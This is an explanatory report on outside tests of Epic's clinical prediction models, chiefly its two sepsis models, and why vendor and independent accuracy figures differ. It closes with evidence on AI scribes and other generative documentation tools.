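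The Deterioration Index's interval of 0.77 to 0.80 in the table shows how precisely the reviewers know the average across places, and a single hospital's result can fall far outside it. The spread of the 15 results suggests a 95% range of 0.66 to 0.91 for the next hospital to test the model. The same calculation for the first sepsis model gives 0.50 to 0.80, so a hospital switching on version 1 could have got anything from results no better than chance to the performance Epic described. Both ranges are approximate because several results come from the same hospitals.

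Missing studies could also have shifted the averages. Unfavourable results may have gone unpublished, and Patel and colleagues acknowledged that excluding conference abstracts and papers without an AUROC might have removed others. The poor result for version 1 from the two Houston emergency departments is not in the pool, although it appeared in November 2024, within the search period. But unfavourable results could also be overrepresented. A hospital has more reason to test a model that its staff distrust, and journal editors may find the failure of a widely used commercial product more interesting than confirmation that it works.

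Epic objected mainly that the review was out of date. A spokesperson told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies examined first-generation models. The spokesperson said that the current sepsis model can be localized and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems, adding that Epic already advises customers to validate and customize models locally.

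The objection is correct about the studies. Several of Epic's models now have a second version, and when Patel and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one published outside test of any second version, that of the sepsis model. The newer versions of the other models may well be better, but nobody outside the company had published evidence of it.

### The revised sepsis model

The four-system study that Epic cited is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, from February 2026. Andrew Wong led it, as he had the 2021 Michigan study. His co-authors included Singh and Lyons, who had also published poor results for version 1, and Tarabichi, who had led the favourable MetroHealth trial.

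The researchers analyzed 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Of these, 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. Version 2 was already triggering live alerts at all four health systems, while version 1 silently scored the same patients. The researchers judged each encounter once and ignored scores from after sepsis began. They then found the threshold at each one where version 2 flagged 60% of the sepsis cases.

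| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset, correct alerts | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded under first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

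Epic's own AUROC range for version 2 was 0.83 to 0.86, from three sites. The researchers cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source. OHSU's result falls inside the range, Michigan's is 0.01 below it, and the other two are clearly above it. The outside test therefore supports the company's AUROC figures.

Some of the high AUROCs probably reflect the mix of patients. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on these same encounters, compared with the 0.54 to 0.72 that Lyons found across nine hospitals. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less, so many of the patients were probably people who came to the emergency department and soon went home, whom a model can easily rank below a patient with sepsis. Most sepsis cases at those two systems also began in the emergency department, and the researchers think version 2 is better at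 detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop during a long stay.

Version 2 still outperformed version 1 on the same patients at every site. With both models set to flag 60% of sepsis cases, version 1's PPV was 7% to 14%. The gain may come from the new method, the local training or both, because all four health systems had localized version 2 on their own past patients, while version 1 had fixed weights. The researchers said they could not comment on the model without localization. A later test at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, used a copy without localization. Its AUROC was 0.86 when each hospitalization was judged once, but 0.62 when every score was judged, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

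The most important change may be in timing, because an alert that arrives hours before anyone has ordered a test could tell a doctor something new. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, version 1's AUROC at Michigan fell to 0.47. In a similar test, which counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases version 2 caught, its median lead over that order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

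These results exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before the result of a complete blood count, a basic blood test, was available. The researchers were following Epic's advice to disregard version 2's scores during the first hour if that result is not yet available, because Epic's own tests found those scores unreliable. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting the excluded cases as missed lowers the sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, and to between 48% and 54% at the other three systems.

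Counting them all as missed is somewhat harsh, since a patient who meets the definition within an hour of arriving may not need a prediction. But these patients still need treatment quickly, and a hospital that reads "60% sensitivity" might assume the figure includes them. The number of these patients depends partly on how fast a hospital's laboratory returns blood counts, which has nothing to do with the model.

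The thresholds are a more practical problem. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to 37 at Emory. Epic recommended starting the evaluation at 25, according to the Tufts researchers. At that setting, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three would have caught more than 60%, with more false alarms. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold because of Emory's good results could miss a large share of its own sepsis patients and would not know unless it checked.

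Version 2 also still produces mostly false alarms. A PPV of 13% to 26% means that for each flagged patient in the study who had sepsis, between three and seven others did not. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts, depending on the health system, to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low.

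As in Houston, live alerts may have made the model look more accurate than it was by prompting the orders that count towards Sepsis-3. The researchers acknowledged this, but found that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2, and noted that version 1 had already been triggering alerts in the same routines. They didn't measure deaths or other outcomes, so the study provides no evidence on whether patients did better with version 2.

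Many hospitals have yet to adopt version 2 of the sepsis model. In August 2025, nearly three years after its release, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it for live predictions, according to Epic. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1. Epic's complaint that outside studies focus on old models is only partly fair, since at least half of the organizations using its sepsis models were still using the old one.

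### Other record vendors

Few independent studies have tested predictive models from other record vendors, and the clearest examples are of older alerts with fixed rules, which fire when, for instance, a patient's pulse, temperature and white blood cell count pass set limits. These alerts don't learn from past patients, so their performance is a poor guide to how a rival's machine-learning model would perform.

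Lowney, Hirth and colleagues, in *Rule-Based Electronic Sepsis Alerts Identify High-Risk Patients Despite Poor Diagnostic Accuracy*, studied a rule-based sepsis alert in a Melbourne hospital that used a record system from Cerner, now Oracle Health. They call the alert a third-party product, but a Cerner employee was the first author of the paper they cite for it. The alert, which the hospital eventually switched off, fired in 4,011 of 142,053 adult admissions in 2018 and 2019. It flagged 1,331 of the 5,058 admissions with sepsis (a sensitivity of 26%), and 33% of the admissions it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value, or PPV).

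The reported AUROC of 0.62 can't be compared with the similar figure for Epic's first model, because it describes a yes-or-no alert, whose AUROC is just the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here 26% and 98%. The study may understate the alert's performance. The researchers ignored alerts from the emergency department but identified sepsis from diagnosis codes for the whole admission, so a patient flagged only on arrival could count as missed.

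Cerner's own evidence had been much more favourable. *A two-stage clinical decision support system for early recognition* (Amland, Lyons and colleagues, 2015), whose first author worked for Cerner, reported a sensitivity of 72% and a PPV of 73% for the company's alert. But the study measured the alert against suspected infection, which is far more common than sepsis, so the two sets of figures cannot show whether Cerner overstated the alert's accuracy, or by how much.

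Cerner's St. John sepsis alert performed poorly in a test in children. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, Mustafa, Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,922 admissions from 2019 at a hospital that used the alert. It flagged 659 children, including only 64 of the 220 who met the study's criteria for sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 29% and its specificity 65%. The paper's summary gives them as 9.7% and 87.6%, but those figures are the share of flagged children who had sepsis (the PPV) and the share of unflagged children who did not.

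The alert fired for 29% of the children with sepsis and 35% of those without, which is slightly worse than firing at random. However, the study's definition of sepsis is uncertain. Doctors who reviewed the records thought that 114 children had it, about half the number who met the study's criteria.

England has a much more divided market, in which the organizations that run public hospitals use more than 20 record vendors. *Prevalence of electronic screening for sepsis in National Health Service acute hospitals* found that the sepsis rule a hospital uses is associated with its record vendor. For example, alerts based on signs of body-wide inflammation appeared only where the vendor was Cerner. Most hospitals with a digital alert used NEWS2, a national score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The survey found no sign that hospitals with digital records had moved to machine-learning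 alerts.

Some vendors sell more ambitious tools. Dedalus' *Digital sepsis management* (2025), a brochure from a European record company, advertises "predictive deterioration alerts" under the name clinalytix Medical AI, alongside the company's Orbis record system. Products like this have had so few outside tests that nobody can say whether Epic's models are better or worse than its competitors'. Epic's shortfalls are known because researchers at hospitals that use its software looked for them.

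## Why do vendor and outside figures differ?

Two teams can test the same model on the same patients and get very different results without either making a mistake. Each has to decide what counts as having the condition, whom to include and which of a patient's many scores to use. Hospitals also differ and change over the years, and live alerts can alter the records that researchers later use to judge the model. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from sepsis, because researchers have tested Epic's two sepsis models in many different ways.

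### What counts as sepsis

Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system based in Boston, ran a silent trial of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model from March to August 2024. It had first localized the model using about 250,000 of its own past encounters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues compared the scores from 198,494 emergency and inpatient encounters with three definitions of sepsis.

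Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, requires organ dysfunction in a patient for whom doctors have ordered cultures and antibiotics. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, requires organ dysfunction and at least two signs of body-wide inflammation. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed for counting cases, requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics.

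| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The PPVs use the alert threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for each definition. Every row uses the same model and patients. If a vendor had used SEP-1 and an outside team had used the Adult Sepsis Event, the model would have appeared to perform worse than the vendor reported, by 0.09.

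The model did best on SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3. Timing may be part of the reason, since AUROC was higher for definitions with later onset. When onset comes later, the model has more measurements and more chances to reach a high score. PPV was still lower for SEP-1 than for Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many encounters met the SEP-1 definition.

Epic identified sepsis for version 1 using billing codes, which staff assign after a patient leaves and can base only on what doctors wrote down. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed therefore counts as not having it, and a low score for that patient counts as correct. Coding habits also differ between hospitals, as *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* points out, so a model trained on codes partly learns the habits of its training hospitals.

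The choice of label may explain much of the gap for version 1. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The 2021 Michigan study, with its stricter definition, found 0.63. But the tests took place in different hospitals, so the definition can't explain all of the 0.20 difference.

Three tests of version 2 all used the name "Sepsis-3" but defined it differently. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* required a two-point rise in the full organ failure score and at least two doses of antibiotics. Researchers at Tufts Medicine used a simpler bedside check of breathing, blood pressure and alertness. The Mass General Brigham test counted sepsis as starting with the culture or the antibiotics, even if the patient met the rest of the definition later.

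Such details can change who is in the study. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, the number of intensive care admissions available for training ranged from 737 to 1,861, depending on the variant of the Sepsis-3 definition and the time window.

### Which patients count

About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 374 of those 135,163 visits involved sepsis. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, one in ten had sepsis, and the model's AUROC for this group was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

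About 70% of the patients without sepsis had gone home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to rank low. Suppose the model ranks a patient with sepsis above a discharged patient 95% of the time, but above a hospital patient without sepsis only 75% of the time:

AUROC = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.89

The 95% figure is hypothetical, but it shows that including easy comparisons can turn a mediocre result among admitted patients into an impressive one overall. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition the gap was even larger, with an AUROC of 0.85 overall and 0.69 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

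Other ways of dividing the patients give the same pattern. At Mass General Brigham, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.95 among patients whom triage nurses had rated less urgent and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the study from Tufts, reports 0.86 for all patients but 0.75 for those over 69, who had twice the average rate of sepsis. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged almost a third of the older patients who didn't have sepsis.

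The easy cases also distort comparisons between the two versions. The Michigan tests of version 1 covered inpatients, while the tests of version 2 added many emergency visits. In an emergency department test by Currey and Tarabichi, which Dutta and colleagues cite, version 1 scored 0.77, within Epic's range, and version 2 scored 0.90. Version 2 is better, but comparing its 0.89 in Boston with version 1's 0.63 in Michigan exaggerates the improvement.

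A hospital needs the figure for the patients whose staff will receive the alerts. Among patients admitted from the emergency department at Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold would have flagged 36% of patients and caught 69% of the sepsis cases. About one in five flags would have been correct.

### Signs that doctors already suspect sepsis

A model can also score well by picking up what doctors have already worked out. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain traces of the answer. Version 1 was vulnerable to this because its inputs included antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens says her team suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

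Kamran and colleagues repeated their test for each kind of order that might show a doctor suspected infection, counting only the model's predictions before that order. The AUROC fell only from 0.62 to 0.61 when the cutoff was the first order for intravenous fluids, but to 0.53 when it was the first blood culture. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect a serious infection, so most of the model's ability to rank patients appeared only after a doctor strongly suspected one.

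Because charts hold little information early in a stay, the researchers also divided the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders on the chart when treatment began. Version 1 did worse before treatment in all five groups, though the gap was smaller when charts had more orders. TechTarget reports that in the five-hospital comparison with bedside scores, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before version 1 reached its higher, more accurate thresholds.

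The evidence on version 2 is better, though one reassuring result is weaker than it looks. When Dutta and colleagues removed scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUROC did not fall under Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event. But both definitions could date the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so there can't have been many later scores left to remove. SEP-1 is a fairer test because its onset time depends on inflammation and organ dysfunction, and under that definition the AUROC fell slightly.

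Removing scores from after the first lactate order had a much larger effect, cutting the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the PPV over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That area usually rises when a larger share of the patients have the condition, so the analysis may have ended up with a sicker group, such as patients whose doctors had ordered the test. If so, part of the fall in AUROC again came from comparing patients who were harder to tell apart.

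The four-system study supports this reading. It moved the cut-off from the time of sepsis onset to the first lactate order for patients who had one, and kept patients without the test in the analysis at the original cut-off. The AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.90, close to the results without the restriction. Version 2 therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, though the Boston result leaves some doubt.

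### One score per stay, or every score

Version 2 calculates a new score every 15 minutes, or 288 scores in a three-day stay. An encounter-level analysis uses one score per stay, usually the highest. A prediction-level analysis compares each score with whether sepsis followed within a set time.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues measured performance at both the encounter level and the prediction level in their silent trial of the unlocalized model at Tufts. The trial covered 31,951 hospitalizations from August to October 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86 at the encounter level but 0.62 at the prediction level. With an alert threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5% at the encounter level and about 4% at the prediction level, which means about 6 and 24 false alerts, respectively, for each true one.

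Five invented patients show how the same scores can produce both results. In this example, the model scores them only every eight hours, to keep the table short. For patients who develop sepsis, the encounter-level analysis takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, it takes the highest score from the whole stay.

| Patient | On arrival | Hour 8 | Hour 16 | What happened | Encounter-level score |
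|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 30 | Sepsis at hour 22 | 30 |
| B | 28 | 20 | – | Sepsis at hour 14 | 20 |
| C | 5 | – | – | Home at hour 5 | 5 |
| D | 8 | – | – | Home at hour 6 | 8 |
| E | 18 | 25 | 15 | Home at hour 23 | 25 |

At the encounter level, there are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The model ranks five correctly, all except B and E, so its AUROC is 0.83.

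At the prediction level, only two scores came within eight hours before sepsis, A's 30 and B's 20. The other eight count as negatives, including A's 40 and 35 and B's 28, which came earlier than that. The model ranks 10 of the 16 positive-negative pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 25, there is one true alert in either analysis, but there are four false alerts at the prediction level and only one at the encounter level.

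Tuttle and colleagues object to evaluating patients with and without sepsis differently. The encounter-level method discards early alarms for patients like A, which requires knowing when sepsis will begin, something no nurse can know at the time. For patients without sepsis, the method uses the whole stay. A longer stay gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm, which should count against it, but at Tufts half of these stays lasted less than five hours, compared with a median of 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

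Prediction-level analysis can also be unfair. It counts A's score of 40 as a false alarm even though A developed sepsis later that day. The encounter-level figure is closer to what staff experience if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, while the prediction-level figure is closer if every high score sets off a pager. The choice makes a large difference at other hospitals too. In the four-system study, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, but at the same thresholds only 2% to 4% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours.

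Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When the Tufts researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An alert at hour 2 would mute another at hour 9, and if sepsis began at hour 11, the analysis would count the first alert as false and omit the second. But a nurse who had responded to the first alert might already be watching the patient. The result is a reason for caution about how hospitals set up alerts, but 0.53 probably understates the value of the alerts that remain.

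Other sites had much better prediction-level results. The four-system study found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour window, and Mass General Brigham found 0.84 with the same eight-hour window as Tufts. One possible reason is that the Tufts researchers calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, then averaged these with more weight on hours that had more patients. This method compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay.

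The other teams seem to have pooled scores from all hours, which makes the model's task easier. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A model can therefore do better in a pooled analysis by scoring new arrivals above patients on the third day of a stay, even if it can't tell which new arrivals will develop sepsis. The Tufts analysis also began two hours after admission, which left out the period with the most alerts.

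Localization could also explain the difference, since all the other sites had retrained the model on their own patients. But the Tufts encounter-level result of 0.86 was well within the range for localized copies. To explain the difference, localization would have to improve individual scores far more than it improved the highest ones. The averaging method is probably the bigger cause, but none of the three studies tried both methods, or both copies of the model, on the same patients.

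### Different hospitals, different years

Even if everyone agreed on all these rules, there would still be real differences between hospitals. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of version 1 and found an I² of 99.7%, which means that chance explained almost none of the variation between the results.

Some of the variation exists within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared episodes with and without sepsis across nine hospital services. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical measurements differed significantly between the two groups, but in intensive care only 37.7% did. Familiar warning signs such as the white blood cell count did not differ significantly in some services, and only lactate did in all nine. Part of the gap between departments may come from patient numbers, since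 even small differences become significant when a department sees enough patients.

At Mass General Brigham, the prediction-level AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with many intensive care patients can therefore expect a lower AUROC than one with a busy emergency department, even if both run the same model. Machine learning models may be less affected by such differences than simple rules, since their performance varied less than that of the fixed scores in the nine-service study.

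Models also become outdated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of measuring and recording data change. The two Houston emergency departments were still using version 1 in 2023, eight years after its most recent training records.

Drift of this kind can change how often a model alerts at a given threshold without affecting the AUROC. The Covid-19 pandemic brought a jump in version 1's alerts at 24 hospitals, but Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the model ranked patients with and without Covid-19 about equally well. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the jump in alerts, which was the change its nurses noticed most. Mass General Brigham found no drift in version 2 in weekly performance checks, but five and a half months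 is a short time to look for it.

Localization should reduce both problems, but it also changes what an outside test can show. At 60% sensitivity, Epic's own tests of version 2 found a PPV of 14% to 20%, and Mass General Brigham got 20%. Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain the close match. If they are right, the match shows that Epic's method of building the model works in Boston, but not that a finished model from elsewhere would have worked there.

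### When alerts change the outcome

When a live alert prompts treatment that prevents the outcome, a test counts the alert as a false alarm, which can make a useful model look worse. The model also appears to overestimate risk, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates this effect with a published model. When the model had flagged an untreated patient, the researchers added a treatment with a chosen probability. If that patient had a bad outcome, they removed that outcome from the data with a second probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUROC fell sharply, although the model's true performance had not changed. A hospital could respond to such a drop by retraining or abandoning a model that still worked.

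Sepsis alerts can also cause the opposite error, making a model look more accurate than it is, because they may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards Sepsis-3. The table shows both effects for an invented model that flags 300 patients.

| | Alerts hidden | Alerts prevent 12 cases | Alerts add 30 cases by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who count as having sepsis | 100 | 88 | 130 |
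| Of those, flagged | 60 | 48 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 55% | 69% |
| PPV | 20% | 16% | 30% |

For outcomes such as death or transfer to intensive care, successful alerts should usually make a model look worse. For sepsis, one of the two effects makes the model look better and the other makes it look worse, and an ordinary accuracy study can't separate them.

The available comparisons don't suggest that live alerts have a large effect on the measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis models. Version 2 had encounter-level AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 in silent trials at Mass General Brigham and Tufts, and 0.82 to 0.92 at the four systems with live alerts. For version 1, Michigan researchers found an AUROC of 0.63 when they excluded stays in which alerts could have reached staff and 0.62 when they included them. Both comparisons are rough, since the version 2 figures come from different hospitals and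 the version 1 figures come from overlapping sets of patients.

Silent trials get much harder to run once staff rely on the alerts. In the four-system study, the researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently at the same time, but they couldn't because the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care.

### Different definitions or overstatement?

An outside team can check whether a gap comes from definitions by applying the vendor's rules to its own patients. If the team gets the vendor's figure, the two sides were measuring different things. No one has done exactly this for version 1, but two results come close. Cull and colleagues got 0.83 with diagnosis codes, and Kamran and colleagues got 0.87 at Michigan when they counted every score up to discharge. Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 was therefore probably accurate under its own definition.

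Epic's figure was still a misleading guide for hospitals. They wanted a model that would warn them about sepsis before doctors noticed it, but the figure gave the model credit for cases doctors had already found. A correctly calculated figure can overstate what a product does if customers reasonably assume it measures something else.

Differences in definition are a much weaker explanation for two of Epic's other models, because people seldom disagree about whether a patient died or missed an appointment. Even in their largest outside tests, the end-of-life model's AUROC was 0.07 lower than Epic's figure, and the missed-appointments model's was 0.19 lower. Epic may have tested these models on patients who were easier to rank, or the models may have fitted their original sites too closely. Outsiders can't tell which, because the model briefs are behind a customer login.

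Even researchers with access to Epic report different figures. Dutta and colleagues give the company's AUROC for version 2 as 0.84 to 0.88, while the four-system study gives 0.83 to 0.86, and both describe tests at three sites. The difference is small and may have an innocent explanation, such as an update or a different way of counting, but readers cannot find out.

To settle such questions, Epic would have to publish the exact rule that defines each outcome, including when the condition begins, preferably as computer code. It would also have to report results separately for each site and for emergency, ward and intensive care patients, with the number of people in each group who had the condition. Readers would also need to know the dates of the data, whether alerts were live, and whether the site had localized the model.

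For a model that scores patients repeatedly, Epic would have to report both encounter-level and prediction-level results and state the time window. A second set of results should include only scores from before the first order for a culture, antibiotics or lactate.

With that information, an outside team could repeat Epic's test on similar patients. If the result were still worse than Epic's, differences in definitions and case mix would no longer be plausible explanations, and the problem would be in the model or the original figure. Epic could publish this information without revealing the formula behind any of its models.

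## What do outside tests show about the generative tools now being added?

Researchers can check a risk score against what later happened to the patient, but many of the features Epic is now adding produce text, such as replies to patients or visit notes, which no later event can prove right or wrong. The best outside evidence on such tools comes from randomized trials of software that listens to visits and writes notes, but the products in those trials were made by companies other than Epic.

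### What the features do and who builds them

The text tools run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The LLM often comes from a different company than the tool built around it. When UC San Diego tested Epic's chart summaries in 2024, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the text using Epic's standard instructions.

Draft-reply tools are meant to help clinicians answer the messages patients send through hospital websites and apps. The tool drafts an answer, and a clinician edits it, sends it or throws it away. Message volume rose by 157% with the Covid-19 pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*.

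Chart summaries condense a patient's earlier notes. According to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby-Dick*. Epic said in February 2026 that clinicians were using its summary feature, Insights, more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025.

AI scribes record the conversation during a visit and draft the clinician's note. Epic's own scribe, AI Charting, was developed from a collaboration with Microsoft, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live*. Microsoft also sells a competing scribe, DAX Copilot. Hospitals use DAX Copilot and products from Abridge and Ambience alongside Epic's record system.

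Epic trained the last group of models to predict what will happen next in a patient's chart rather than to write prose. It trained them on Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from more than 300 million patients.

| Feature | Who built the version tested | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies | Epic, often with GPT-4 | Hospital pilots and a small blinded comparison |
| Chart summaries | Epic, with GPT-4 | Comments from 10 physicians |
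| Notes from recorded visits | Microsoft, Nabla, Abridge, Ambience | Two randomized trials and a large observational study |
| Predictions from pooled records | Epic, with Microsoft Research on the first models | The developers' own tests |

### What to measure in a text

AUROC requires a score for each patient and a yes-or-no outcome. A drafted note has neither, and two very different notes about the same visit can be equally good. Researchers therefore count omissions (important facts the text leaves out) and hallucinations (facts it invents). They also measure how much clinicians edit the draft and how much time it saves, or ask raters to score it on a checklist. Whether the text leads a clinician to a better or worse decision matters most for patients, but none of the scribe trials used that as its main outcome.

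Error rates depend heavily on what the researchers count. Suppose that 1% of the sentences in an AI's drafts are false, each draft has 50 sentences, and errors occur independently:

share of drafts with at least one false sentence = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

A vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even if two in five drafts contained an error. Published figures also vary widely. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, cite one test of AI summaries with an omission rate of 3.45% and another in which 47% of summaries left out something clinically relevant. This may be partly because the first test counted small pieces of text while the second counted whole summaries.

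### Do AI scribes save time?

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual note-writing. The two-month trial began in November 2024. The university and the National Institutes of Health funded it, and UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* does not list either vendor as a funder.

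Physicians with Nabla cut their average time on a note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla's advantage was about 23 seconds a note rather than the full 41.

The saving with DAX was small and could have been due to chance. Its confidence interval overlaps widely with Nabla's, so the results do not show that Nabla is the better product. Physicians used the tools in only about 30% of their visits. If Nabla's whole effect came from those visits, it would have cut the time spent on notes for those visits by roughly a third.

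*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) tested Abridge with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin. Three groups received the tool at different, randomly assigned times over 24 weeks, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The university's hospitals and the National Institutes of Health funded the trial. The hospitals bought their licences from Abridge, which contributed no money.

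A much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres that all used Epic's record. It compared changes among the 1,809 who received a scribe with changes among those who didn't. At four of the centres, clinicians chose whether to have one, so the adopters may have differed from the others in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

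| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Five centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomized | Randomized | Observational |
| Tools | DAX, Nabla | Abridge | DAX, Abridge, Ambience |
| Time on notes | Nabla −9.5%, DAX −1.7% | −20 minutes a day | −16 minutes per 8 hours of scheduled care |
| Work outside clinic hours | – | −11 minutes a day, may be chance | −3 minutes, may be chance |

The Wisconsin figures leave out a small share of extreme readings. The reduction in after-hours work had looked statistically significant before the researchers removed those readings.

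These savings are modest. At the five centres, total time in the record fell by 13 minutes, slightly less than the drop in time spent on notes, so clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the chart. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks, worth an estimated $167 a month in fees. Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved more, at 27 minutes of documentation time per eight scheduled hours, but only about a third of adopters used it that much.

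Even these figures may be too high. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote several of the sepsis studies and the five-centre study, put the savings in the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day in a comment that OncoDaily reposted. He warned that some of these estimates might be too high because they rely on Signal, Epic's own database of how staff use its software. The five-centre study also used Signal. Researchers who aren't paid by a vendor may therefore still depend on a vendor's measurements, and Epic now sells a scribe that competes with the ones they are timing.

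The result also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section when using Abridge, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A hospital that replaces its human scribes with the software might save money while its doctors spend more time on notes.

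Clinicians like the tools more than the time savings would suggest. In Wisconsin, 56% of clinicians had high work exhaustion without the tool and 35% with it, and burnout scores fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Burnout scores also improved at UCLA, though the researchers treated this as a secondary result that needs confirmation. These are self-reports from people who knew they had the new tool, so some of the benefit may come from expectation or novelty. The benefit could also be real but have little to do with time saved, since clinicians in Wisconsin described paying more attention to patients and feeling less mental strain. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

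Not every study found less burnout. Harvey and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in burnout symptoms in a single medical group, although clinicians there spent less time on notes. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rated the evidence for time savings as low certainty, and its range for the average saving included zero. Most of that evidence concerned Abridge and DAX.

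### How accurate are the notes?

Physicians in the UCLA trial said that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. They also reported one mild patient safety event. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed while reviewing drafts.

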